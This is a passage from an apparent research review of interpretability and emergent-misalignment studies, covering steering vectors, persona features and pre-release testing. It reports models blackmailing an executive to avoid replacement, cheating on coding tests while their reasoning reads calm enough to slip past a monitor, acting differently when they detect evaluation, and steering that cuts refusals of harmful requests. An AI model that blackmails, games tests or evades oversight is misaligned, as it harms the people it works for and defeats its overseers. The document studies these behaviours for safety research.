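Ablation could measure this directly. Let *L* be the model's error in predicting an answer *C*, so that a lower *L* means a more likely answer. A researcher could replace a latent's activity on the prompt with its average activity over many prompts, and see how much *L* rises. But that takes a separate run for every latent, and the sparse autoencoder had about two million. Attribution approximates all of these changes from the gradient of *L*:

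δᵢ,ₜ = −(**g**ₜ·**d**ᵢ) ((**a**ₜ − **ā**)·**d**ᵢ)

Here **a**ₜ denotes the activations at token *t* of the prompt, **ā** is their average over many prompts, **d**ᵢ is the direction of latent *i*, and **g**ₜ is the gradient of *L* with respect to the activations. The first factor measures how a small increase in the latent's activity would change the error, and the second measures how unusual that activity is on this prompt. A latent that could produce the answer but is no more active than usual therefore scores zero. The researchers average the score over the prompt's tokens.

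They then subtract the score for a good answer *C*′ to the same prompt. The prompt's activations are the same in both cases, because the model processes the prompt before it writes anything, so only the gradients differ:

δᵢ,ₜ − δ′ᵢ,ₜ = −((**g**ₜ − **g**′ₜ)·**d**ᵢ) ((**a**ₜ − **ā**)·**d**ᵢ)

Suppose a latent's activity is 3 above average, and the gradient along its direction is −0.2 for the bad answer and +0.1 for the good one. Its attribution is 0.6 for the bad answer and −0.3 for the good one, a difference of 0.9. If the latent contributed equally to both answers, the difference would be zero.

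The formula assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the latent's actual activity and its average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge that this assumption can fail, so they used attribution to choose latents and steering to test them.

### The provocative latent

They tried the method on two models with different kinds of misbehaviour. The first had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers from it. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, and they collected 148 pairs of appropriate and undesirable answers from it.

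In each case, the researchers took the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences. They steered the misbehaving model away from each latent and a separate, well-behaved model towards it. Many of these latents changed the behaviour. Fewer of the 100 latents with the largest activation differences did so, and their average effect was smaller.

The same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. Of all the latents tested, it also steered the well-behaved models most strongly towards each kind of misbehaviour, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The 53% is presumably in percentage points, since the model had shown no misalignment before steering.

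The latent promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and it activates most strongly on long, emotionally charged political arguments. Steering with it produced aggressive text that often contained violent or extreme rhetoric, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature.

The attribution result makes this better evidence than steering alone, because it connects the latent to answers that the models wrote without intervention and relies on activity from before the answer began. However, the 53% and 40% figures come from adding the latent to well-behaved models, so they do not measure how much the misbehaving models depended on it.

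The two behaviours may also be more similar than they sound. The latent may control an over-the-top style that would count as misaligned when it produces violent rhetoric, and as undesirable validation when it leads the model to agree with a user's grievance in extreme terms. One check would be to compare steered answers with the bad answers that each model writes without steering. Another would be to apply attribution to a harmless contrast, such as formal and casual answers. If the provocative latent ranked first there too, its first place for both behaviours would be much less informative.

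### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's researchers took the opposite approach, choosing the concepts first and then looking for their effects. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built a vector for each of 171 emotions in four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories in which a character experienced a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics.
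2. The researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, then over all the stories for that emotion.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions.
4. They removed the directions that accounted for half of the variation in emotionally neutral text, since these could reflect something other than emotion.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user reports taking Tylenol, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active as the stated dose rises to dangerous levels, even though the rest of the prompt stays the same.

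The researchers also asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the more closely a vector's activity without steering tracked the model's preferences, the more steering with that vector tended to shift them, with a correlation of 0.85.

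The vectors also affected two kinds of misconduct. In one test, the model acted as a company's email assistant and learned that another system would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across scenarios of this kind. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. (The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.)

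In the other experiment, the model faced programming tasks whose requirements it could not meet honestly, but it could pass the tests by exploiting a flaw in them. Steering towards "desperate" again increased the misconduct, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. The researchers derived the vectors from stories about fictional characters rather than fitting them to blackmail or code, which makes this a stronger test of a shared feature than fitting a separate direction to each behaviour would be.

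The effect was not always visible in the text. Reducing "calm" produced cheating with outbursts in capital letters. Increasing "desperate" raised cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical, so a monitor that checked for emotional language would miss those cases.

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* found a similar effect in a smaller experiment on an open model, Gemma 3 12B, which chose blackmail in about two-thirds of runs on one prompt. Steering along a direction that separated "desperate" from "calm" could raise or lower that rate. A different direction predicted whether the model would choose blackmail, but steering along it with standard methods did not control the choice. Some features similarly detect a word without affecting the output.

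### Emotions or situations

A vector built from stories about desperate people will also capture the situations those people are in. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that models may represent situations, such as an agent running out of options, and that emotion vectors capture these situations because people describe them in emotional language. Steering with an emotion vector would then work only when the emotion and the situation occur together.

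Peiris draws much of the evidence from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. Vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while vectors for negative emotions made them less common. Yet desperation, a negative emotion, rose before the model cheated on tests. The vectors for "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, both made the model more careful. On the situational reading, both vectors could represent a setting in which mistakes have serious consequences.

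Different emotions could have different effects, as they do in people, so these results do not rule out the emotional interpretation. Peiris acknowledges this but objects that it makes the theory hard to refute. The proposed test is to measure emotion vectors in episodes where the model concealed its own rule-breaking, for which Anthropic reported sparse autoencoder features but not emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors did not change while the concealment features were active, monitoring emotions would miss some of the most serious misconduct.

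Both readings are compatible with one direction affecting both blackmail and cheating, but they differ in what that direction represents and therefore in which other behaviours it should affect.

### A direction that changes refusal and flattery

One feature might influence two behaviours just by changing which words the model is likely to use. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) reduced 27 emotion vectors to two axes, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). They then steered Llama 3.1 8B along each axis.

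Increasing arousal made the model refuse less and agree more with users' stated opinions. On one set of harmful requests, refusals fell from 87% to 5% at the highest strength. On one set of political questions, agreement with the user rose from 78% to 84% under higher arousal and fell to 61% under lower arousal. Nine random directions had almost no effect on either behaviour.

The largest changes in refusal are misleading because they occurred when steering along the arousal axis at a strength that also pushed 29% to 71% of outputs outside the model's normal range. At less than half that strength, the share was below 2%, and refusal showed the same trend but changed much less.

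Sun and colleagues suggest that refusal depends heavily on a few words. The phrase "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of the model's refusals, while compliant answers often began with "Here" or "Yes". Typical refusal words also have lower valence and arousal in the model's representation. When the researchers froze the scores of 21 such tokens at their values for the first word of the answer, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%. Freezing 21 random tokens did not change the refusal rate.

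Steering might therefore reduce refusals without changing how the model assesses the request. This explanation has less direct support for flattery, because the researchers measured flattery with multiple-choice questions, where it is less obvious how words such as "can't" and "Here" would affect the answer.

### Whether models represent being tested

A feature that represents being tested could influence many kinds of behaviour, because a model might act differently whenever the feature is active. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for such a feature in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study, where the prompts in each pair differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluation. They took the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt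 as the feature's direction.

Heidari and colleagues then used the direction to separate prompts in an honesty benchmark from real users' conversations. In every model, the best layer scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random directions scored near 0.5. The benchmark and the conversations also differ in topic, style and length, and they cite a warning that probes of this kind can respond to the format of a prompt. The result shows that the models represent some difference between the two sets, but that difference may not be purely whether the model is being tested.

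The models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge scored each answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing the answer because of it), and at least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. The direction did not predict which prompts led to such remarks. Its correlation with the judge's score never exceeded 0.19, about the same as for random directions.

Steering towards the evaluation side nevertheless made the remarks more common. The average score rose by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effects were irregular, and some settings produced empty answers. Heidari and colleagues describe no random control for the steering. They measured only what the models wrote about being tested, so the experiment does not show whether the same direction affects honesty, refusal or anything else.

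Anthropic tested some of these wider effects by suppressing three vectors in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, as reported in the model's system card. The vectors represented being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. With them suppressed, the model mentioned evaluations less often and misbehaved somewhat more. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted help causing harm. Deception rose slightly, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

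The control vectors came from pairs of ordinary sentences with similar structure, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, which made them a stricter test than arbitrary directions. They had modest or no significant effects. The experiment is fairly good evidence that representations of being tested affect both what a model writes about evaluations and how readily it helps with misuse, but these representations do not seem to control misbehaviour in general.

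### How often steering changes other behaviours

A direction that changes two behaviours is less remarkable if most directions do. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured this for 67 behaviours in three open models. They steered towards each behaviour they could reliably control, at five strengths, and had another model score the answers for all 67 behaviours.

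Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect. The typical effect was small, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007. A random direction is therefore a weak control. A better comparison for a supposed shared feature is another meaningful feature that also changes the model's output.

A single pattern, mostly a shift between long, explanatory answers and short ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects of steering. When Ong and colleagues scored answers written without steering, the strongest pattern accounted for only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variation. Steering made behaviours that were mostly separate in ordinary use change together. Two behaviours that respond to the same direction may therefore have no common cause without steering.

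Some side effects also depended on which of the two behaviours the researchers steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. If a single feature drove both behaviours, the two effects should have the same sign. Among pairs where steering towards each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two steering directions cannot capture this asymmetry because it is the same in either order. Similarity measures of this kind explained at most 23% of the variation.

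The strength and location of the intervention also matter. A moderate amount of Anthropic's "anger" vector increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Testing only one strength could have led to the wrong conclusion about anger. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), standard steering vectors pushed behaviour the wrong way at most layers in three of four tasks.

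### Whether steering follows the model's usual route

Even a large and specific effect may come through a pathway that the model does not normally use, as with the misleading patching directions described earlier. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions often produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. Some of these differences have no effect on later layers, but others can activate hidden pathways.

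*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how easily this happens by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the models' normal answers did not change. The researchers then trained a search for directions that would switch an answer between "he" and "she". When the hidden pathways used units that visibly left their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions depended mainly on those pathways.

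One test for false successes held later parts of the network within their normal range and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. This worked better than measuring how far the intervention had moved the activations from normal, which did not reliably identify false successes. The first test was less reliable when each unit stayed within its own normal range and only the combination of their values was unusual.

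In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed this kind of abnormal dependence. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task showed it when the researchers barred the search from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. False successes therefore seem uncommon in ordinary use but more likely when a search has to find some direction that works. These tests involved a choice between two words, so the rates may not apply to steering whole answers.

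Nobody has applied this check to the provocative latent or the emotion vectors. The provocative latent's role is hard to isolate because many of the other latents in the top 100 could also steer the models towards or away from the same misbehaviour. The model may use several of these latents together, or they may all influence a later feature that the method did not identify. To measure how much either behaviour depends on the provocative latent, researchers could suppress it alone in both misbehaving models, then suppress the other high-ranking latents while leaving it in place.

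## Whether a common persona or a common format explains the spread

Narrow training can spread harmful behaviour to unrelated subjects, but researchers disagree about why. Three explanations have the most support.

On the inference account, the model revises its estimate of who is speaking and uses that estimate on every subject. The best-known evidence for this is the toxic persona latent that Wang and colleagues found. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the most general version of the idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, where they argue that training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. They apply this to a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if speaking in the 19th century. That behaviour is harmless, so a loss of safety training would not explain it.

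On the accumulation account, the spread occurs because training on the narrow task changes weights that other behaviour also depends on, and the effects need not add up to a recognisable character.

According to the resemblance account, trained behaviour spreads most to inputs that the model already represents as similar to what it was trained on. These may include inputs that share only the training data's format.

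### The case for convergence

If one persona explains the spread, models trained on different harmful subjects should change in the same way. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each of several such models. According to Li and colleagues, the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8.

Interventions also support a common cause. Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized changes to selected features, which reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six training domains without harming performance on the narrow task. They used the same features for every domain, so the misalignment caused by different kinds of harmful data must have depended on some of the same features, at least before it returned with longer training.

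Neither result shows that the common element is a persona. A direction shared by models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice could represent either a bad adviser or something about giving advice.

### Distance in the untrained model

Li and colleagues make the most detailed case for resemblance. They fine-tuned six open models on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, all of which they list as full fine-tuning. For the test, they sampled 2,000 prompts from a public site where people compare chatbots and kept the 822 that a small model could answer harmfully when told to be evil.

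Their measure of distance for a test prompt *x* uses the original model's activations:

*d*(*x*) = 1 − cos(**h**(*x*), **μ**)

Here **h**(*x*) is the activations at the prompt's last token, and **μ** is their average over the training prompts. After fine-tuning, a judge scored the model's answers from 0 to 100 for malice. Li and colleagues sorted the test prompts by distance, divided them into groups of at most 20, and averaged the scores in each group. The rank correlation of −0.73 mentioned earlier is between distance and these group averages. The correlation was only −0.07 in the original models, so the fine-tuning must have created the pattern.

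The distance is probably a weaker guide to any single prompt than −0.73 suggests, because averaging over groups removes much of the variation between prompts. Li and colleagues also report each model's best-performing layer, though many other layers gave similar results.

A more serious problem is that some requests, such as those for advice, leave more room for a harmful answer than others, such as those for translation. For the three advice datasets, the prompts closest to the training data were also the most open-ended, so openness could explain part of the correlation. For insecure code, closeness and openness were not related in this way, and the correlation with malice was still strong.

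Distance also fails to predict the effect of small changes to a prompt. When Li and colleagues appended random tokens to the eight standard questions, the average malice score for the same question varied by 51 to 74 points, but the correlation between score and distance was close to zero. They predicted the scores better with a direction **v**, which they fitted by regression to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts. The predictor (**h**(*x*) − **μ**)·**v**, calculated from activations averaged over the answer, correlated with malice at 0.53 to 0.75 for random tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. Fitting **v** requires answers from the fine-tuned model, so this predictor can't be calculated before fine-tuning.

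### The same content in another format

Li and colleagues tested the effect of format directly by rewriting the training data. They turned a bad answer about blood donation into a coding task with fields for a new exercise routine and dietary supplements. They turned an assistant's stated fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos into a function that returned the same sentence. They also rewrote insecure code as conversational advice. On average, changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5%.

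This is good evidence that the subject of the harmful data does not determine the spread on its own. It agrees with Vetter and colleagues' finding that question-and-answer pairs cause misalignment more reliably than documents with the same content. However, the rewriting changed more than the layout. Telling a worried user something false is stronger evidence of a bad character than writing a function with the same false rule, so the inference account could also predict the drop. The insecure code changed in the opposite way. The original contained a flaw without comment, while the conversational version told the user that fixing it was "unnecessary fussiness".

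It is also unclear which format causes more misalignment. Li and colleagues write in their introduction that advice causes more than code, but when describing their results they report that misalignment dropped when they changed the format in either direction. If insecure code caused less misalignment after being rewritten as advice, then the advice format cannot be what makes a dataset cause misalignment.

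The test used ordinary questions without code. The experiments with Python templates showed that a model trained on code can seem aligned on such questions but misbehave in a code-like format. Some of the 52.5% may therefore be misalignment that the test missed. Testing every model in both formats could check this.

### Directions from code and advice

Li and colleagues next compared the misalignment directions of models trained on data in different formats:

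| Model | Training data compared | Same format? | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | Yes | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | No | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | No | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | Yes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | No | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | No | −0.12 |

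The medical advice and unpopular tastes datasets share almost nothing except their conversational format, yet their directions were much closer than those from two versions of the same medical advice. The earlier evidence for convergence may therefore have come partly from comparing datasets with the same format.

High cosines can also be misleading because a model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which can make two unrelated directions look similar. *Whitening* rescales the activations to correct for this. When Drake and Eberstadt whitened the directions from four Qwen2.5-32B models, the cosine between financial and sports advice fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The closest pair was insecure code and medical advice, at 0.27, although these differ in format. Directions from separate training runs on the same code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise in the estimates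 does not explain the low values between datasets.

The whitened results weaken the case for a single misalignment direction, but they don't support grouping by format either. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the persona is a partly shared subspace in which each dataset mostly uses its own direction. This is compatible with Nadaf's persona subspace, which also had several dimensions.

Ablation gives a more direct test of whether two models use the same direction. Li and colleagues found that an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. In a similar test on Qwen, Drake and Eberstadt found that removing the medical model's own direction halved its misalignment, while removing the code model's direction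 did not reduce it.

Both experiments show that a direction found with one dataset may be useless for repairing a model trained on another. The increase in Olmo is harder to interpret. The two directions were almost perpendicular, so removing one should have had little direct effect on the other. The code direction might represent something that normally restrains the model, or removing any direction of that size might have caused damage. Removing a random direction could rule out the second possibility, but Li and colleagues' comparison does not include this test.

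### One character or several patterns of behaviour

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. If it were, a fine-tuned model should behave much like a model told to be evil. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models under an evil system prompt. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning but only −0.08 with the evil prompt.

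The contrast between the averages does not hold in every model. With the evil prompt, the correlation was −0.66 in Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning, but +0.69 in Gemma. An evil system prompt is also present in every conversation, whereas a persona learned from code might become active mainly when a prompt resembles code. The experiment is therefore evidence against a persona that is equally active on all prompts, but not against one that some prompts activate more than others.

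Domingues and colleagues looked for differences in what misaligned models do. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They expressed the increase in each behaviour as a fraction of the largest increase possible. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight standard questions, the largest difference in any one behaviour was typically 0.28. Random variation in the test items would produce a difference of about 0.07.

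If every harmful dataset strengthened the same persona, models with equal overall misalignment should have had more similar profiles than they did. The differences could come from several personas, or from one persona combined with effects specific to each dataset. The pairs also included different original models, which may express the same persona differently. At the highest rates of misalignment the profiles were much alike, perhaps because they had little room left to differ.

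### Task and topic

Format is often confounded with task (what the user asks the model to do). In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated task from subject by building 12 datasets, one for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from each dataset and tested it on all 12.

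Misalignment spread more strongly to a new subject with the same task than to a new task with the same subject. It also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both let the model tell the user what to do. A developer who tests a medical model by asking for advice on other subjects would therefore see more of the spread than one who asks for summaries of medical text. But summaries also leave less room for harm, and misalignment was generally more common on prompts that left more room for harm.

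Askin and colleagues removed that difficulty with an artificial language. They trained a small model from scratch on sequences in which a "subject" determined the input and a "task" determined which parts of the input to return. Each task had two possible answers, and the researchers labelled one of them misaligned. When they trained the model to give that answer for one subject and task, the behaviour again spread more readily to similar tasks than to similar subjects.

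Neither answer was better or worse in itself, and the training text contained no characters, so this kind of transfer does not need a persona. Askin and colleagues also found that transfer was broader for tasks the model had learned well, and suggest that such tasks may rely on computations shared across subjects. This favours the accumulation account for at least some of the spread, though it does not show what happens in a model trained on a lot of text about villains.

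### Misalignment carried by harmless data

In *subliminal learning*, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model through data that does not visibly show the trait. Askin and colleagues made a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning a model on one subject and task, and used the original model as the student. In one version, the student wrote its own answers to benign prompts, and the teacher supplied only the probability it assigned to each token the student wrote.

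The student became misaligned even when a filter kept its harmful answers out of training, but how misaligned it became depended heavily on the prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the misalignment rate averaged 67.2% after training on a broad set of prompts and 24.5% after training on mathematics problems, compared with 6.7% for the original model.

It had much less effect on where the misalignment appeared. Askin and colleagues showed this in Qwen3-14B by using one model as the teacher and another to write the answers. One had learned bad medical tutoring and the other bad sports summaries. The table gives the student's rates of misalignment:

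| Teacher | Writer of the answers | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Financial tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutor | Medical tutor | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutor | Sports summariser | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summariser | Medical tutor | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summariser | Sports summariser | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

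Changing the writer made little difference, but changing the teacher altered the whole pattern of results. The medical teacher made its students worse at medical tutoring than at sports summaries, and the sports teacher did the reverse. A single persona that varied only in strength could not easily produce these results.

The results also limit how much resemblance to the training data can explain. The prompts stayed the same and the answers mattered little, so the pattern must have come from the teacher's probabilities, which reflect the teacher's own harmful training. Because the student and teacher began with the same weights, learning to match those probabilities may have moved the student's weights towards the teacher's. The accumulation account fits this well. The inference account could also fit if the probabilities are evidence about a character, but that character would have to behave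 differently depending on the task.

### Dependence on the fine-tuning method

The persona's role can also change while the data stays the same. In the Qwen2.5-32B models that Drake and Eberstadt trained on insecure code, misalignment fell as the number of trainable weights grew. So did the cosine between the persona direction and the change in the model's activations:

| Training method | Movement along the persona direction | Misaligned answers |
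|---|---|---|
| Adapter of rank 1 | 0.17 | 10.4% |
| Adapter of rank 32 | 0.11 | 5.1% |
| Adapter of rank 64 | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| All weights | −0.10 | 0.3% |

The small adapters moved the model towards the persona, and full fine-tuning moved it slightly away. Full fine-tuning on secure code had nearly the same effect, so the insecure code did not cause the movement away. The persona direction came from models trained with adapters, which may have made the adapters look better aligned with it.

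Measurements of training error support Drake and Eberstadt's view that small adapters use the persona as a shortcut. Before fine-tuning, adding the persona direction to the activations made the insecure code easier to predict. After full fine-tuning, it made almost no difference, presumably because the model had learned to write insecure code by other means. They made the same measurement after full fine-tuning on three kinds of bad advice. Across the four datasets, the larger the persona's effect on training error, the higher the rate of misalignment, from 0.1% for code to 21.7% for medicine. The datasets' order did not follow from how openly harmful their answers were.

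In another experiment, they removed the persona direction throughout adapter training on insecure code. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction, but the model still wrote insecure code nearly as often. This is better evidence than Nadaf's removal experiment that the persona accounts for the spread but not the narrow skill, because in Nadaf's experiment the narrow behaviour disappeared too. However, the result comes from one training run.

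These experiments also count against the idea that misalignment is just the loss of earlier safety training. Fine-tuning moved all the instruction-trained models back towards the base model by a similar amount, whether the code was secure or insecure and whichever method the researchers used, but only some of the models became misaligned.

The contrast between adapters and full fine-tuning does not seem to be general. Li and colleagues' insecure-code models gave malicious answers after what they list as full fine-tuning, and so did GPT-4o in other work. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the choice barely mattered for bad advice. They trained five open models on unsafe medical or sports advice with many different settings, and compared the rate of unsafe answers in the training domain with the rate in another domain. The two rates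 were related by

Φ⁻¹(*p*_new) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*_trained)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the corresponding position on a normal curve. For instance, if α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers 50% of the time in its own domain would do so 31% of the time in the new one. At 84% in its own domain, the figure would be 54%.

For each pair of domains, models from different families fell close to one line. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slope β differed by at most 0.13 between adapters and full fine-tuning. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so a developer could reduce the spread only by also weakening the trained behaviour. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset, none gave better broad alignment without a higher training error.

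The two sets of results are compatible if the method matters mainly when the harmful data is very unlike ordinary questions. Mukherjee and colleagues trained and tested on advice, whereas Drake and Eberstadt found the difference between methods with code. The latter had predicted that bad medical advice would spread with either method, but had not tested this with adapters. The lines are less reliable for models that were not used to fit them, typically explaining 67% of the variation for unsafe advice.

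Changing which layers to train had a larger effect. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself questions was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The slope was lower for the last layers in all ten pairs of domains. Sycophancy showed no such difference and spread almost completely in every case.

Some unsafe behaviour still spread when only the last three layers were trained, even though this training cannot change how a middle layer represents a prompt. Strengthening a persona feature in the middle of the network therefore cannot be the only cause of the spread. The last layers might learn to respond differently to features that are already active. Unsafe words the model has already written could also activate a persona as the answer continues.

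The choice of which weights to train may also explain an unusual result in Domingues and colleagues' benchmark. Qwen3.8-27B showed almost no misalignment after training on any of the 13 datasets. The adapters changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers, because the other 48 use a different mechanism to move information between tokens. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this limited the adapters' effect, so the result does not show that the model would resist other kinds of fine-tuning.

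### Where the accounts overlap

The persona and format explanations are partly about different questions. A prompt's resemblance to the training data predicts whether it brings out a trained behaviour, while a persona feature is a possible mechanism for producing that behaviour. A format could activate a bad persona, and accumulated weight changes could connect the two. Changing the speaker's name to "Assistant", for example, changes both the template's text and what it implies about the speaker.

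The persona and format explanations make different predictions about spread between formats. If spread depends mainly on the model's estimate of the speaker's character, careless medical advice should spread about equally well from prose and from code, provided that both versions are equally good evidence of carelessness. If it depends more on resemblance between prompts, each version should spread mainly to prompts in its own format. The accumulation account makes no firm prediction without a measurement of which weights the tasks share.

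Nobody has tested the accounts against one another under the same conditions. Domingues and colleagues point out that each one is based on a different combination of data, models and training methods.

### An experiment to separate them

A direct test would vary format and content independently:

1. Write harmful answers about medicine and computer security, each as conversational advice and as code. Have people check that the two versions of each answer seem equally harmful and equally careless. Write good versions of all four datasets as controls.
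2. Fine-tune separate copies of one model on the eight datasets, using both adapters and full fine-tuning. Stop at a similar rate of harmful answers in the training domain, because stronger training would increase the spread by itself.
3. Test each model on prompts that change only the subject, only the format, or both, while keeping the task the same.
4. Repeat the tests while holding the persona feature at a fixed level, with a random direction as a control. Extract the feature with Nadaf's identical-answer method, so that it does not encode a format.

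The accounts predict different results:

| Account | Same format, new subject | New format, same subject | Persona feature held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Strong spread | Strong spread | Most of the spread disappears |
| Resemblance without a persona | Strong spread | Weak spread | Little change |
| Accumulation | Depends on shared weights | Depends on shared weights | Little change unless those weights act through the feature |

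Holding the persona feature fixed matters most if format has a large effect. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to 30% of prompts in its training format and 10% in another, a difference of 20 percentage points. If the intervention reduces the difference to 4 points, most of the format's effect passes through the persona. If the difference stays near 20, the format works in some other way.

Removing the feature completely would make this comparison unreliable, because if both rates fell to zero, the difference between them would disappear whether or not the format had been acting through the persona. Holding the feature at an intermediate level avoids this problem. So does measuring the probability the model assigns to prepared good and bad answers, which can change even when the model writes no bad answers.

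## Finding shared features before a model is released

Testing reveals a harmful link between a cue and a behaviour only if the test includes the cue and collects enough answers. Neither is likely to happen by chance. Developers can instead search for cues automatically, examine the training data, or compare the model with an earlier version of itself, and each approach can find links that the others miss.

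### How many answers a test needs

After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign examples, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when Dubiński and colleagues asked it to answer with a Python string. They already knew which format to try, but a small test could still easily have missed the behaviour.

If a behaviour appears in a fraction *p* of answers, the chance that *n* independent answers all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, that must be no more than 0.05, so

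*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

At a rate of 0.41%, this comes to about 730 answers. A test with 100 answers would see nothing two times out of three.

A tester who does not know the cue has to multiply that number by the number of candidate cues. Checking 100 cues one at a time takes 73,000 samples. If the behaviour appears only when two cues occur together, checking all 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs takes about 3.6 million samples. Checking all sets of three would take 118 million.

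More samples also bring more false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would flag about 3,600 of the 3.6 million. More samples also don't help if the questions fail to elicit the behaviour. For example, a test without the two questions that exposed GPT-4o's misalignment would probably have missed it.

One way to need fewer samples is to exaggerate what training changed. Goodfire's *model diff amplification* does this with logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities:

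amplified logits = logits after + α (logits after − logits before)

Suppose training raised the probability of a token that begins a bad answer from 0.04% to 0.4%. With α = 1, the probability rises roughly tenfold again, to about 4%, and a tester needs about 75 samples instead of 750. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent. The method also amplifies only what training changed on the prompts in the test, so if the behaviour depends on a cue, the tester still has to include that cue in the prompts.

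### Searching for cues with SURF

SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), which Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, introduced, starts from a suspected behaviour and searches for prompts that bring it out. It needs only the model's answers. It works as follows:

1. Collect a list of *attributes*, which are short descriptions of a prompt, such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues took theirs from the training prompts of Tülu 3, a model whose developer, Ai2, has published all its training data.
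2. Write a rubric that describes the behaviour and when it would be inappropriate.
3. Draw up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits them all. A round usually has 360 such prompts.
4. Give each prompt to the target model, and have a judge score the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
5. Add the results to a store that keeps only the highest-scoring prompts.
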